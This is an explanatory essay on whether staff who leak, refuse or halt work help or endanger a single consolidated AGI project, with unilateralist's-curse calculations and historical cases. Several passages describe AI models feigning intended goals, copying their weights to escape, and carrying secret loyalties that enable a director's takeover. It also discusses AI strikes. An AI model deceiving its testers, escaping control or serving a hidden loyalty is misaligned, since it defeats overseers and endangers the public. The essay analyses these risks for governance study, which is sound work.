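# Conscientious insiders in a single AGI project: safeguard or hazard?

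## What a single AGI project is and what its staff can do to stop it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every kind of mental work. Several companies are competing to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. A *consolidated AGI project* would replace that competition with one national or international organisation that develops all of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems in its territory or alliance.

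A merger is appealing partly because it removes rivals who might do something rash. If any of five companies can build a dangerous system, everyone's safety depends on the least careful of the five. But a single project would still employ hundreds or thousands of people, each of whom could act alone. Someone who thought the work unsafe might warn a regulator, pass documents to a newspaper or shut down a machine.

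A *conscientious insider* is a staff member or contractor who acts against the wishes of the project's leaders in this way because they believe its work is dangerous or wrong. The term excludes people who act for money or for a foreign power. People disagree about whether conscientious insiders make a single project safer or more dangerous, and the answer depends partly on the kind of project.

### Forms a single project could take

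The most familiar model for a single AGI project is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a version in which the US government takes direct control of all AGI development. The government might not need to buy any companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel firms to accept defence contracts. By taking most of the computing hardware for its own project, the government could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

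A second form keeps the project in private hands with heavy state support. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) imagines a listed company, "AGI Corp", with shareholders worldwide. Governments could subsidize it and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and the United States could waive antitrust law to let it buy those competitors. The company would remain subject to ordinary law, and the government could still halt development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom takes no position on whether one such company would be better than several.

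In the international form, several countries would own the project together and share what it produced. It is usually named after CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that its member states run jointly, or Intelsat, which began as an intergovernmental consortium for communications satellites.

People want a single project for quite different reasons. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. That would be a single project only if the private developers joined it or stopped their own work. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who is at the other end of the political spectrum, objects in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) to leaving what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

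People in the AI industry have also discussed the international version. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in October 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), one of them was the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, the main laboratories would merge or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply frontier models to the participating countries.

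Altman preferred an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave the companies separate. In his remaining scenario, which he called "terrible", a single developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and prevents every rival from getting hardware. That would also produce something very like a consolidated project, without anyone having agreed to it.

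Opposition to a single project takes several forms. Adam Thierer argues against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI Futures' *AI 2040* recommends nearly the opposite of consolidation: making all AI research public, letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delaying superintelligence until 2040.

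Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is probably the most careful comparison of one project with several, and it tentatively concludes that centralising is "probably net bad". Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can also race each other. Its main worry is concentrated power. A merger would remove competing developers, who have both the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice. Forethought thinks a well-designed project could have checks and balances, but these would be a matter of policy, which leaders can reverse more easily than they can end competition between separate developers.

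No consolidated AGI project exists as of December 2026, though some ventures have names or slogans that suggest one does. US officials have likened the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that began in November 2025, to those of the Manhattan Project. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, describes the programme as a scheme for using AI in science. Its first round funds 278 projects in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and universities lead 168 of them.

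President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force that coordinates federal policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and the companies it deals with have signed only a voluntary accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint organisation for safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but they would continue to compete.

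### What an insider can do

Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams who work directly with the models to learn of a new danger before the project's leaders do. Those teams could respond in ways that range from complaining to committing a crime. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how far each departs from what the project would accept.

| Act | Who else must cooperate for it to succeed | Can anyone undo it? | Is it authorised? |
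|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | The managers who hear it | Yes, the person can withdraw it | Usually |
| Refusal to work | Colleagues, who must refuse too, unless the person is hard to replace | Yes, the person can return or a replacement can take over | Seldom, unless a law or contract grants the right |
| Resignation with a public warning | Nobody for the resignation; for the warning, an audience with some influence over the project | The project can fill the post, but nobody can unsay the warning | The resignation, yes; the warning, only if it reveals no secrets and breaks no agreement |
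| Disclosure to an authority | An official with the power, the security clearance and the will to act | Largely, as long as the authority keeps the information to itself | Sometimes, depending on the law and the recipient |
| Leak to the press or an outside group | One willing recipient, and then a public that reacts | No | No |
| Halting a training run | Perhaps nobody at first; the leadership, if the halt is to last | Usually, at a cost in time and money | Only where the project grants pause authority, a recognised right to stop work at once, subject to later review |
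| Sabotage | Perhaps nobody | Sometimes, if colleagues find the damage in time | No |

The first two acts, objecting and refusing to do the work, put pressure on the project but leave the decision with its leaders. Even a correct objection may achieve nothing. Refusal puts somewhat more pressure on the project, and in a few industries the law protects it. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American aviation, where staff may decline work they reasonably believe would violate aviation rules. One engineer's refusal will rarely stop a large AI project, but a whole team's might if the project cannot find the team's skills elsewhere.

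Staff can openly resign, and people in the industry already do. Two workers left major developers over the risks of AI, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A company's former employee can often say a good deal in general terms without revealing secrets. Someone who leaves a classified project might not be free to confirm that it exists, in which case a public warning starts to look like a leak.

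Disclosures also differ by who receives them. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recipient:

- the employer, when the person tells someone inside the organisation;
- a government body, such as the regulator for the industry;
- the public, which usually means the press but includes anyone else outside the organisation and the relevant government bodies.

Handing a document to a friendly research charity therefore counts as public disclosure, even if the charity never publishes it. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who thought that going anonymously to journalists might work best for urgent and serious concerns, but who would have preferred a more direct and structured channel if one had existed.

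This scheme fits a private company reasonably well. Staff at Bostrom's AGI Corp could complain to management and then, if management ignored them, to a regulator with the power to shut the work down. In a government-run project, the government is the employer, so an employee who wants to appeal to someone outside the project has to find another part of the state, such as a legislature, a court or an independent inspector, which may know nothing about the project. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt's death. In an international consortium, a scientist might report a safety concern to their own government, believing it to be the proper authority, and other member states might consider this espionage.

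Towards the bottom of the table, the more drastic action is not always the harder one to undo. Stopping a training run would probably cause more of an uproar inside the project than emailing a reporter, but it is easier to reverse. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can normally restart from the last copy. Nobody can recall a document once a newspaper has printed it, and a hostile government can read it there. A mistaken halt is therefore less damaging than a mistaken leak, at least when a delay of some days does no great harm.

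Sabotage here means deliberate and usually hidden damage to the project's models, data or equipment. It is worse in a way that the table does not show. When someone halts a run openly, colleagues can see what happened, ask why and overrule the decision. A saboteur relies on colleagues not knowing, so they can't consider the saboteur's reasons, which may be good. They may also go on trusting a system that someone has secretly altered, which could make an unsafe project even less safe.

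Insiders may also find it hard to judge the danger, and secrecy makes this harder. Secret projects commonly practise *compartmentalisation*, letting each person know only what their own task requires. An engineer might see an alarming test result and not know that another team has already fixed the fault. Or several people might each know part of a serious problem that none of them can see whole. Wilson and colleagues describe something like this even at the aircraft maker Boeing, which is not a secret project. Whistleblowers there had each observed safety hazards but could not present the full story because they were unaware of one another.

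### The unilateralist's curse

A leak, a halt or an act of sabotage can be a *unilateral act*, meaning that one person can carry it out without the others' consent, and it affects everyone. An internal objection is not unilateral, because it changes nothing until somebody else agrees. Unilateral acts are subject to the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the act happens more often than is best, because the person who most overestimates its value acts first.

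Suppose ten people in an office are planning a surprise farewell party for a colleague, and each wonders whether she would rather know. Nine decide, correctly, that she will enjoy the surprise. The tenth remembers her grumbling about a birthday years ago, makes too much of it, and tells her. Nobody was malicious or especially careless, but the nine who judged correctly could not protect the secret by keeping quiet themselves. In an office of thirty, the secret would be even less safe, because more people could make the same mistake.

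Rival AI developers are in much the same position as the ten colleagues. If nine companies hold back a dangerous system, the tenth can still release it. Consolidating them into a single project deals with that version of the unilateralist's curse, but another remains within the project, where any of a thousand employees might leak a confidential file because they believe the world needs to see it.

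The party story simplifies a little by assuming that the nine were right, which nobody in a real project could be sure of. The majority might be wrong because its members all hear the same reassuring briefings, or have staked their careers on the work. In that case, the one person who breaks ranks helps everyone. Much of the disagreement about conscientious insiders is about how often that would happen, and how much harm a lone dissenter would do when mistaken.

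There are broadly three views. The first is that conscientious insiders protect the project, because they see its dangers first and, with no rival developers left, hardly anyone else could expose those dangers. The second is that they endanger it, because in a large enough staff someone will eventually leak or sabotage work that the others had good reason to continue. The third is that dissent should go through official channels, which would require the project to hear an objection, and perhaps to stop work while it does, without leaving the outcome to one person's judgement.

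## The case that dissenting staff protect the project

People who want insiders to be able to dissent need not believe that insiders are usually right. Their point is that a single project would have few other ways of discovering that it was making a mistake. As a chain of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. The people who train and test a model learn of a danger before anyone else.
2. A single project has no competitor, market or rival laboratory to expose its errors.
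3. Its leaders have reasons to discount bad news.
4. So staff who are prepared to act against the leaders' wishes are among the few checks left.

The least controversial of these arguments is probably that staff see dangers first. Most products can't hurt anyone until somebody uses them, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an AI model might escape before its training has finished, by copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto computers outside the developer's control. New abilities can also surprise the developers. An inspector who waits for a finished product could therefore arrive too late.

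Ordinary employees also know a good deal, at least today. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, working as a technical employee at an AI company probably closes more than half the gap between an outside researcher's knowledge and the chief executive's, despite some compartmentalisation. This is an informal guess about companies whose staff talk fairly freely to friends elsewhere. A classified project would presumably tell its engineers less.

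### What a merger removes

Competing developers expose one another's malpractice. Forethought points out that they also have a reason to publish safety research, because it makes them look more responsible than their rivals. And they sell their models to many people, who might notice something wrong. A sole developer could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a competitor.

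The government would also be a less independent judge. Forethought expects AGI developers to work closely with the US government however many projects there are. But there is only one President, and with fewer projects, each can have closer ties to the administration, so officials who ought to restrain the project would increasingly be its partners.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power, which at the extreme could let a few people take permanent control of the country. Formal limits on the project, such as limits on lobbying or making money, might not hold, because it is unclear what would make a hugely powerful project obey them. Forethought has not seen a plan it considers nearly robust enough.

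Forethought also acknowledges that its analysis is uncertain. Its preference for several developers depends partly on two judgements: that the government could protect several projects against theft, and that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) is below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much more likely might agree with Forethought about the checks a single project lacks and still want a merger, but would then have even more reason to want some check inside the merged project.

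### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Leaders might still correct their own mistakes if they listened to their staff. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo explains why they might not. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and signed the "Right to Warn" letter on employees' freedom to raise safety concerns.

Kokotajlo predicts that whoever first builds AGI will by default keep it secret for some months. Only the leaders, the security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do, while the project used those systems to build stronger ones. He guesses that the public already learns of a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. Leaders would want to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, faster work by competitors, and enemies who might get the project shut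 down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

In this scenario, only a few dozen people would assess whether the new systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo recalls that physicists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that they calculated and argued for a while before concluding it was safe. He expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes but fewer calculations and little outside help, since each extra expert might leak information.

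Such a group would tend towards reassuring answers. Its members would have approved the safety methods themselves, and would not want to believe they had been taking huge risks. The AI systems might also be pretending to have the goals their developers intended. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is safe, though he stresses that he isn't confident in any of this.

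Kokotajlo argues that the project's leaders would tell the President about it early, because a whistleblower might otherwise alarm him into shutting it down. They would also ask for his help in keeping the technology from China. When an insider later came forward, the President's first thought would be "Traitor!" Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could close the project without the President's approval, and he thinks the White House could help to suppress or discredit the disclosure.

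If he is right, a secret project badly needs checks, but a lone insider may be unable to provide one. Kokotajlo doesn't ask staff to leak. He wants companies and governments to make secret development impossible, and his tentative proposals include the following:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its systems reached certain benchmark scores, a company would publish how well its best internal models performed.
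- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was using internally.
- The company would publish a *safety case*, a document explaining why it believed it was not endangering the public, and employees could criticise it online without anyone vetting their posts first.

Freedom to criticise the safety case would help dissenting staff most, because an engineer who disagreed with it could say so. Outside access to the model would also help. If an engineer claimed that the model was deceiving its testers, thousands of other people could try to reproduce the behaviour, and the public would not have to choose between one employee's word and the company's.

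Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He would still keep the model weights from terrorists, and he accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner. Openness would have one less drawback for a consolidated project than for today's companies, because the project would have no domestic competitors who could benefit from what it disclosed.

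Not everyone agrees. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* treats secrecy as potentially desirable for a company whose AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. In a long reply to *Training AGI in Secret*, a commenter argues that whoever chooses the system's goals will hold power, and that going public would probably lead the government to take over that choice. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions under his proposals, though many more people would join the debate.

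### Why a power grab needs willing staff

Staff can restrain a project's leaders without telling anybody outside, because the leaders need them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. People in those jobs can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell someone about it. Some military commanders refused their orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says this probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

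Inside an AGI project, the equivalent of an unlawful order might be an instruction to give a model a *secret loyalty*. Such a model would appear to serve the institution that used it while really working for one person, perhaps the project's director. If the armed forces later relied on that model or its successors, the director could use these models to seize power. At present, creating a secret loyalty would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. *The main impact from automated AI production*, a 2026 essay, estimates that perhaps dozens or hundreds of people have a reasonable view of what goes into a major release, and that several see any given small change.

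Those colleagues would matter more if there were only one project. If several developers had similar abilities, a government could use one company's AI to monitor another's. A sole developer would know far better than anyone else how to hide or detect a secret loyalty in an AI. Its own audits wouldn't rule one out, because the AI systems doing them might have the same loyalty.

Refusing to build something is also a less risky kind of dissent than leaking. One refusal rarely stops anything, so a mistaken one does the project little harm. A power grab fails only if enough people refuse to take part. People who distrust individual judgement can therefore accept refusal as a check and still oppose leaks. But people can refuse to take part in a power grab only if they recognise it. The South Korean commanders could see what they were being asked to do, whereas an engineer whose manager wants a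 small change to some training data may have no idea that it is part of a plot.

### Too few informed people

Compartmentalisation makes that kind of ignorance normal, and automation could leave very few people who know anything. This is the main objection to relying on insiders, and people who worry about concentrated power often raise it themselves. Forethought illustrates it with an invented Project Prometheus, in which the US government centralises AI development in 2030. The director, Dr Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. With no engineers left in a position to refuse, he orders those systems to build a secret loyalty into all their successors, including the ones that run military drones and tanks.

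Human staff could disappear from the project even if its director isn't plotting anything. *The main impact from automated AI production* points out that AI workers are far cheaper than software experts, and that the work may eventually go better without humans. A company might also keep its employees but stop giving them important work. The people who stayed involved longest would probably be executives, senior research directors and the government officials closest to the project. They are also likely to have the most invested in the project's success.

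Even the staff who remained might not keep up with the research. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a workshop that concluded human oversight would probably decline as AI did more of the research. The workshop also concluded that faster progress would make it harder for anyone, including researchers and executives, to notice a dangerous development, understand it and intervene.

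Staff would lose bargaining power as well as information. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) cites the episode as a sign of how much employees can influence management, although here they used their influence to restore a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. *AI safety has 12 months left* (2026) argues that the threat to leave works only while leaving causes a problem that the company can't solve some other way, and suggests that safety researchers may remain scarce for only 12 to 18 months.

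Bargaining power and information don't always go together. A whistleblower has to know what is happening but can be easy to replace. Refusing to work gives someone leverage only if they are hard to replace, and they may know very little about the project as a whole. If staff lose both bargaining power and information, a remedy for one loss might not fix the other.

The objection is easy to overstate, though. A few dozen informed people are more than enough for one disclosure, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the secret as well as the number of people who know it. Automation may even increase staff numbers for a while by making each worker more productive and so more worth hiring, but *The main impact from automated AI production* suggests this is unlikely to last long in frontier research.

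The harder problem for a few dozen people would be getting anyone to believe them, especially if they worked in separate compartments and couldn't confirm one another's accounts. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* advises potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see before acting, whom they would contact and what evidence would convince that person.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

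If the danger is that too few people will know, one reply is that the project should guarantee a minimum. *The main impact from automated AI production* proposes keeping enough people "in the loop" for internal debate and whistleblowing to keep a developer on course. Forethought is more specific about what those people should know and do:

- A significant number of employees should know what the models can do, how the project is using them and what it has trained them to do, even when this is too sensitive to publish.
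- Employees from several teams, along with auditors, should have access to the most powerful AI research systems, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty that the others are unable to detect.
- Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do the whole job.

Forethought regards legal protection for whistleblowers as a failsafe in case these measures don't bring a problem to light.

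Dividing development between human teams would preserve some bargaining power as well as information, because a director could not finish a model unless several groups each agreed to do their part. Requiring only a human signature would achieve much less, because an official could sign off a thousand changes a day without understanding them. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which humans would have to explicitly approve, and help with, any improvement that an AI system made to itself or to another AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that it is unclear what would make such approval meaningful.

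Neither Forethought nor *The main impact from automated AI production* specifies how many informed people would be enough. The number probably matters less than who they are. Fifty people whom the director chose for their loyalty might be a worse check than fifteen from separate teams who were free to talk to one another. Informing more people also adds risk, because each is another target for foreign spies and another person who might raise a false alarm.

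A single project might be better able to accept those drawbacks than a company is now. In a competitive industry, a developer that keeps humans involved may fall behind one that doesn't. A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could accept some delay, unless its leaders believed they were racing China.

AI systems could do some of the refusing themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. This would preserve part of the check that human staff now provide, but a project's leaders decide what its models learn to refuse and could train them to obey instead. *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* adds that AI workers would struggle to gain the leverage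 of human workers, because a company could respond to a simple AI strike by restoring its systems from backups.

Leaders could also cancel a guarantee that kept humans informed. Forethought replies that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that other powerful people would resist losing the information and influence they already had. Both points are reasons to set up the guarantee early, while the project still depends on its researchers.

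Brookings' *Researchers united* accepts that a single employee may not be able to stop a release, but argues that AI researchers could together insist on a say in how companies test models and direct research. Forethought suggests that they use individual pledges to form a coalition modelled on the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project contributors founded in 1945. Those scientists organised after they had built the bomb, and still had enough influence to support the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. AI researchers who waited until they had built AGI might find that the project no longer needed them.

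## The case that dissenting staff endanger the project

The more people a project keeps informed, the more likely one of them is to see a danger that isn't there and act on it. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can arise even in a group of sensible, loyal people with good intentions.

### How good intentions lead to too many leaks

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a simple mathematical model of the curse. Several people can each do something that affects everyone, such as leaking a document. The leak has a true value, V, which is above zero if it would do more good than harm. None of them knows V, so each person estimates it with a random error and leaks if the estimate is above zero.

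The model makes several assumptions:

- Everyone wants what is best for the world, and they disagree only about whether the leak would achieve it.
- One person is enough, and it makes no difference to the result who that person is.
- Each person relies on their own estimate, without asking the others or wondering why they have stayed silent.
- The errors are independent of one another, and are as likely to be too high as too low.

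Suppose that V is −1 and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The leak is then about as harmful as a typical insider's estimate is inaccurate. The chance that somebody leaks follows in four steps:

1. An insider's estimate is above zero only if their error is greater than 1.
2. A standard normal error is greater than 1 about 16 per cent of the time. A lone insider therefore leaks with a probability of 16 per cent and stays silent with a probability of 84 per cent.
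3. With five insiders, the secret survives only if all five stay silent. The chance of that is 0.841 to the power of five, or 42 per cent, so the chance of a leak is 58 per cent.
4. With twenty insiders, the chance that all of them stay silent is only 3 per cent, so the chance of a leak is 97 per cent.

The chance of a harmful leak is 1 − F(−V)^N, where N is the number of insiders, V is the leak's true value (negative when the leak is harmful), and F(x) is the probability that an insider's error in estimating that value is smaller than x.

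Whether anyone leaks depends on the highest of the twenty estimates, much as the bidder who most overrates the prize tends to win an auction. If the twenty people pooled their estimates and leaked only when the average was above zero, they would go wrong about four times in a million. Under the principle of conformity, people in this position should therefore hold back and give weight to the others' judgment.

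Extra insiders also make a good leak more likely, but only up to a point. If the leak were worth +1, a lone insider would wrongly stay silent 16 per cent of the time, while two insiders would both stay silent less than 3 per cent of the time. Going from two insiders to twenty therefore adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of a good leak, but raises the chance of the harmful leak from 29 to 97 per cent.

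The chance of a harmful leak depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Colleagues read the same reports and talk to one another, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. The table shows the chance of a harmful leak when their errors are independent, when half the variance (a measure of spread) in each person's error comes from a shared source, and when everyone makes the same error.

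| Number of insiders | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

If twenty insiders all make the same errors, they behave like one insider. This equally weakens the fear that a large staff will endanger the project and the hope that a large staff will protect it. For example, twenty people who all believed the same misleading safety report are no more likely than one to raise a justified alarm.

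The model also assumes that people leak as soon as they think leaking would do slightly more good than harm. Someone who risks prison would presumably want to be surer. If each insider leaks only when they estimate the leak's value at above 1, and errors are independent, the chance of the harmful leak falls to 2 per cent with one insider, 11 per cent with five and 37 per cent with twenty. The same caution would make a lone insider miss half the leaks worth +1, but a group of twenty would still almost never miss one. In this model, some fear of punishment therefore improves outcomes in a large group but worsens them when only one person knows.

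### One project, one set of secrets

A merger could give more people access to the same secrets. Forethought points out that a larger project has more of some weak points, including people and buildings, so a big enough single project might give spies and thieves more ways in than several smaller ones.

The number of insiders matters most for the worst leaks. Suppose a leak has a value of −3. Each insider has about a 1 in 740 chance of misjudging it badly enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is below 1 per cent in a group of five and 74 per cent in a group of a thousand. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

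A leak from a single project would also reveal more. If somebody leaks OpenAI's methods today, Google's and Anthropic's remain secret. A merged project would presumably combine the best methods of all three, and a well-placed employee could leak them all.

Most employees wouldn't be so well placed, though. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs would not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. A single project would also have more money for security and closer access to government expertise. Forethought thinks the project's weights would be harder to steal, although rivals would probably try harder and start sooner.

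People also seem to leak much less often than the simple model implies. Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) estimated the rate from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over the FBI's forensic science. Its lowest estimate is that about four in every million insiders expose the secret each year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure.

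Grimes's highest estimate of the exposure rate is about 60 times his lowest. For a thousand people over five years, his formula gives a 2 per cent chance of exposure at the low rate and 66 per cent at the high one, too wide a range to plan around. He deliberately made the low rate generous to the secret-keepers by assuming that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM. But he concedes that his estimates might be too high because he used only secrets that came out.

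The Manhattan Project's record is reassuring about deliberate leaks, but not about careless ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), citing the project's official history, reports that security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people. Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943 investigators traced several sermons in the American South about the devastating energy of uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

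The official history of the Manhattan Project attributes its secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and less to the threat of punishment. An AGI project that many of its own engineers considered reckless couldn't count on that kind of loyalty.

### Leaks that help rivals

A leak would probably do the most harm by speeding up a less careful developer. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that within a few years new algorithms will matter more than ten or even a hundred times as much computing hardware. It predicts that American laboratories will leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the United States will lose the lead it needs as a result. An engineer who gives a journalist a technical memo to prove that a model is dangerous might also reveal how to build it.

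The value of such a disclosure can be hard to judge even decades later. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published its findings. Its staff accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build one, but they thought it was more important to undermine the secrecy that left nuclear policy to a small elite. More than 35 years later, Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps still too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

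The harm from a leak depends largely on what the insider releases. A rival would learn little about how to make a better model from test results showing that a model deceives its operators, and might become more careful after seeing them. Some technical secrets could even be worth sharing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that if one state solved AI alignment and shared its methods, other states would probably adopt them.

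Insiders can't always separate the two kinds of information. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, adopted a policy of marking every internal project as secret, private or public, because alignment research can turn up ways to make AI systems more capable. Staff who were unsure what they could share had to consult the project's leader, which an engineer considering a leak could hardly do.

It is also unclear how much of the information lost to rivals would come from people acting on conscience. Situational Awareness says that spies can learn the laboratories' secrets by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. While that is true, conscientious leakers probably make little difference. They would matter more in a consolidated project that had stopped these other leaks.

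### Halts at the wrong time

The mathematics is the same when one person can stop something that the others would be right to continue. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a training run is worth +1 and each of twenty engineers would halt it after estimating its value as negative, at least one halts it 97 per cent of the time.

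A needless halt shortens the project's lead, and the project may need that lead to be careful. Forethought argues that a developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down later, in the period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when caution matters most. If a project that is six months ahead loses three months to false alarms about fairly weak models, it has only three months left when a dangerous model arrives. If it falls behind, a less careful developer may reach superintelligence first.

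This argument works only if the halts are long or frequent, but a long halt requires the leadership's support, so it is no longer a unilateral act. The more likely nuisance is the tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which some people repeatedly undo what others have done.

The argument also assumes that leaders would use the time they had saved for safety. Forethought doubts this would be easy. If a government had merged its developers to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder, even with a larger lead. Such a project might never pause unless its staff insisted.

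### Spies among the dissenters

A foreign agent inside the project could pose as an engineer worried about safety, which would provide a respectable reason to ask what other teams are doing, collect alarming documents and talk to people outside. If security staff found the documents, the agent could claim to be a whistleblower. A foreign intelligence service could also approach a sincere dissenter while pretending to be a journalist or a safety charity, and the dissenter might never find out.

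*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls insider threats a big problem at the leading American laboratories. It points out that many of the laboratories' researchers are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party is known to pressure people through their families and finances. Others might mistake someone under that pressure for a conscientious insider.

An insider can also be both a conscientious dissenter and a spy. Ted Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos when he offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1944. He told his contact that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Hall spied for a foreign power out of concern for the fate of the world, and a colleague who heard him worry about an American monopoly might have taken him for a harmless idealist.

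An ordinary spy, however, has little reason to go public, because a newspaper story about the project's safety failures would set off a search for its source and put the spy's access at risk. The risk of espionage is greatest when someone secretly passes technical documents to an outsider, and much smaller when someone signs a warning that contains no secrets. A project that treated both as suspected espionage would lose the warnings and might still fail to catch the spies.

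Screening people by nationality has drawbacks too. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and AI Frontiers suggests that background checks might be impossible to complete for many of the people the project would want. During the Cold War, the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

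### What suspicion does to a project

Leaders who fear leaks may tell their staff less. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, an early proposal posted on the LessWrong forum, tried to use that fear against unsafe projects. Its title refers to Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the NSA in 2013, and to "unfriendly AI", an older term for AI whose goals conflict with human interests. The post imagines a defence or intelligence agency building AGI in secret and ignoring its own staff's warnings. It suggests that researchers publicly pledge to fight unsafe AGI development "in whatever way I can", even by revealing the risks to the public.

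The proposal aims to make managers suspect that their cleverest people might turn against them, so that they take precautions that slow the work down. This does not depend on anyone leaking. AI Frontiers reports that the NSA took such precautions after Snowden's leaks, requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, had already developed a similar theory that fear of leaks imposes a "secrecy tax" on unjust organisations, whose leaders communicate less and so think less well and lose power. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, doubts this. She expects that leaders who fear leaks will continue talking but stop writing things down, and that the officials most willing to keep records would suffer most.

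If she is right, candid safety assessments might be the first things to disappear from a frightened AGI project. The leaders could carry on much as before, but an engineer who wanted to check whether a model was safe would have less to read. Suspicion would then weaken the people who are supposed to protect the project, and those who still had information would have fewer colleagues who could correct them.

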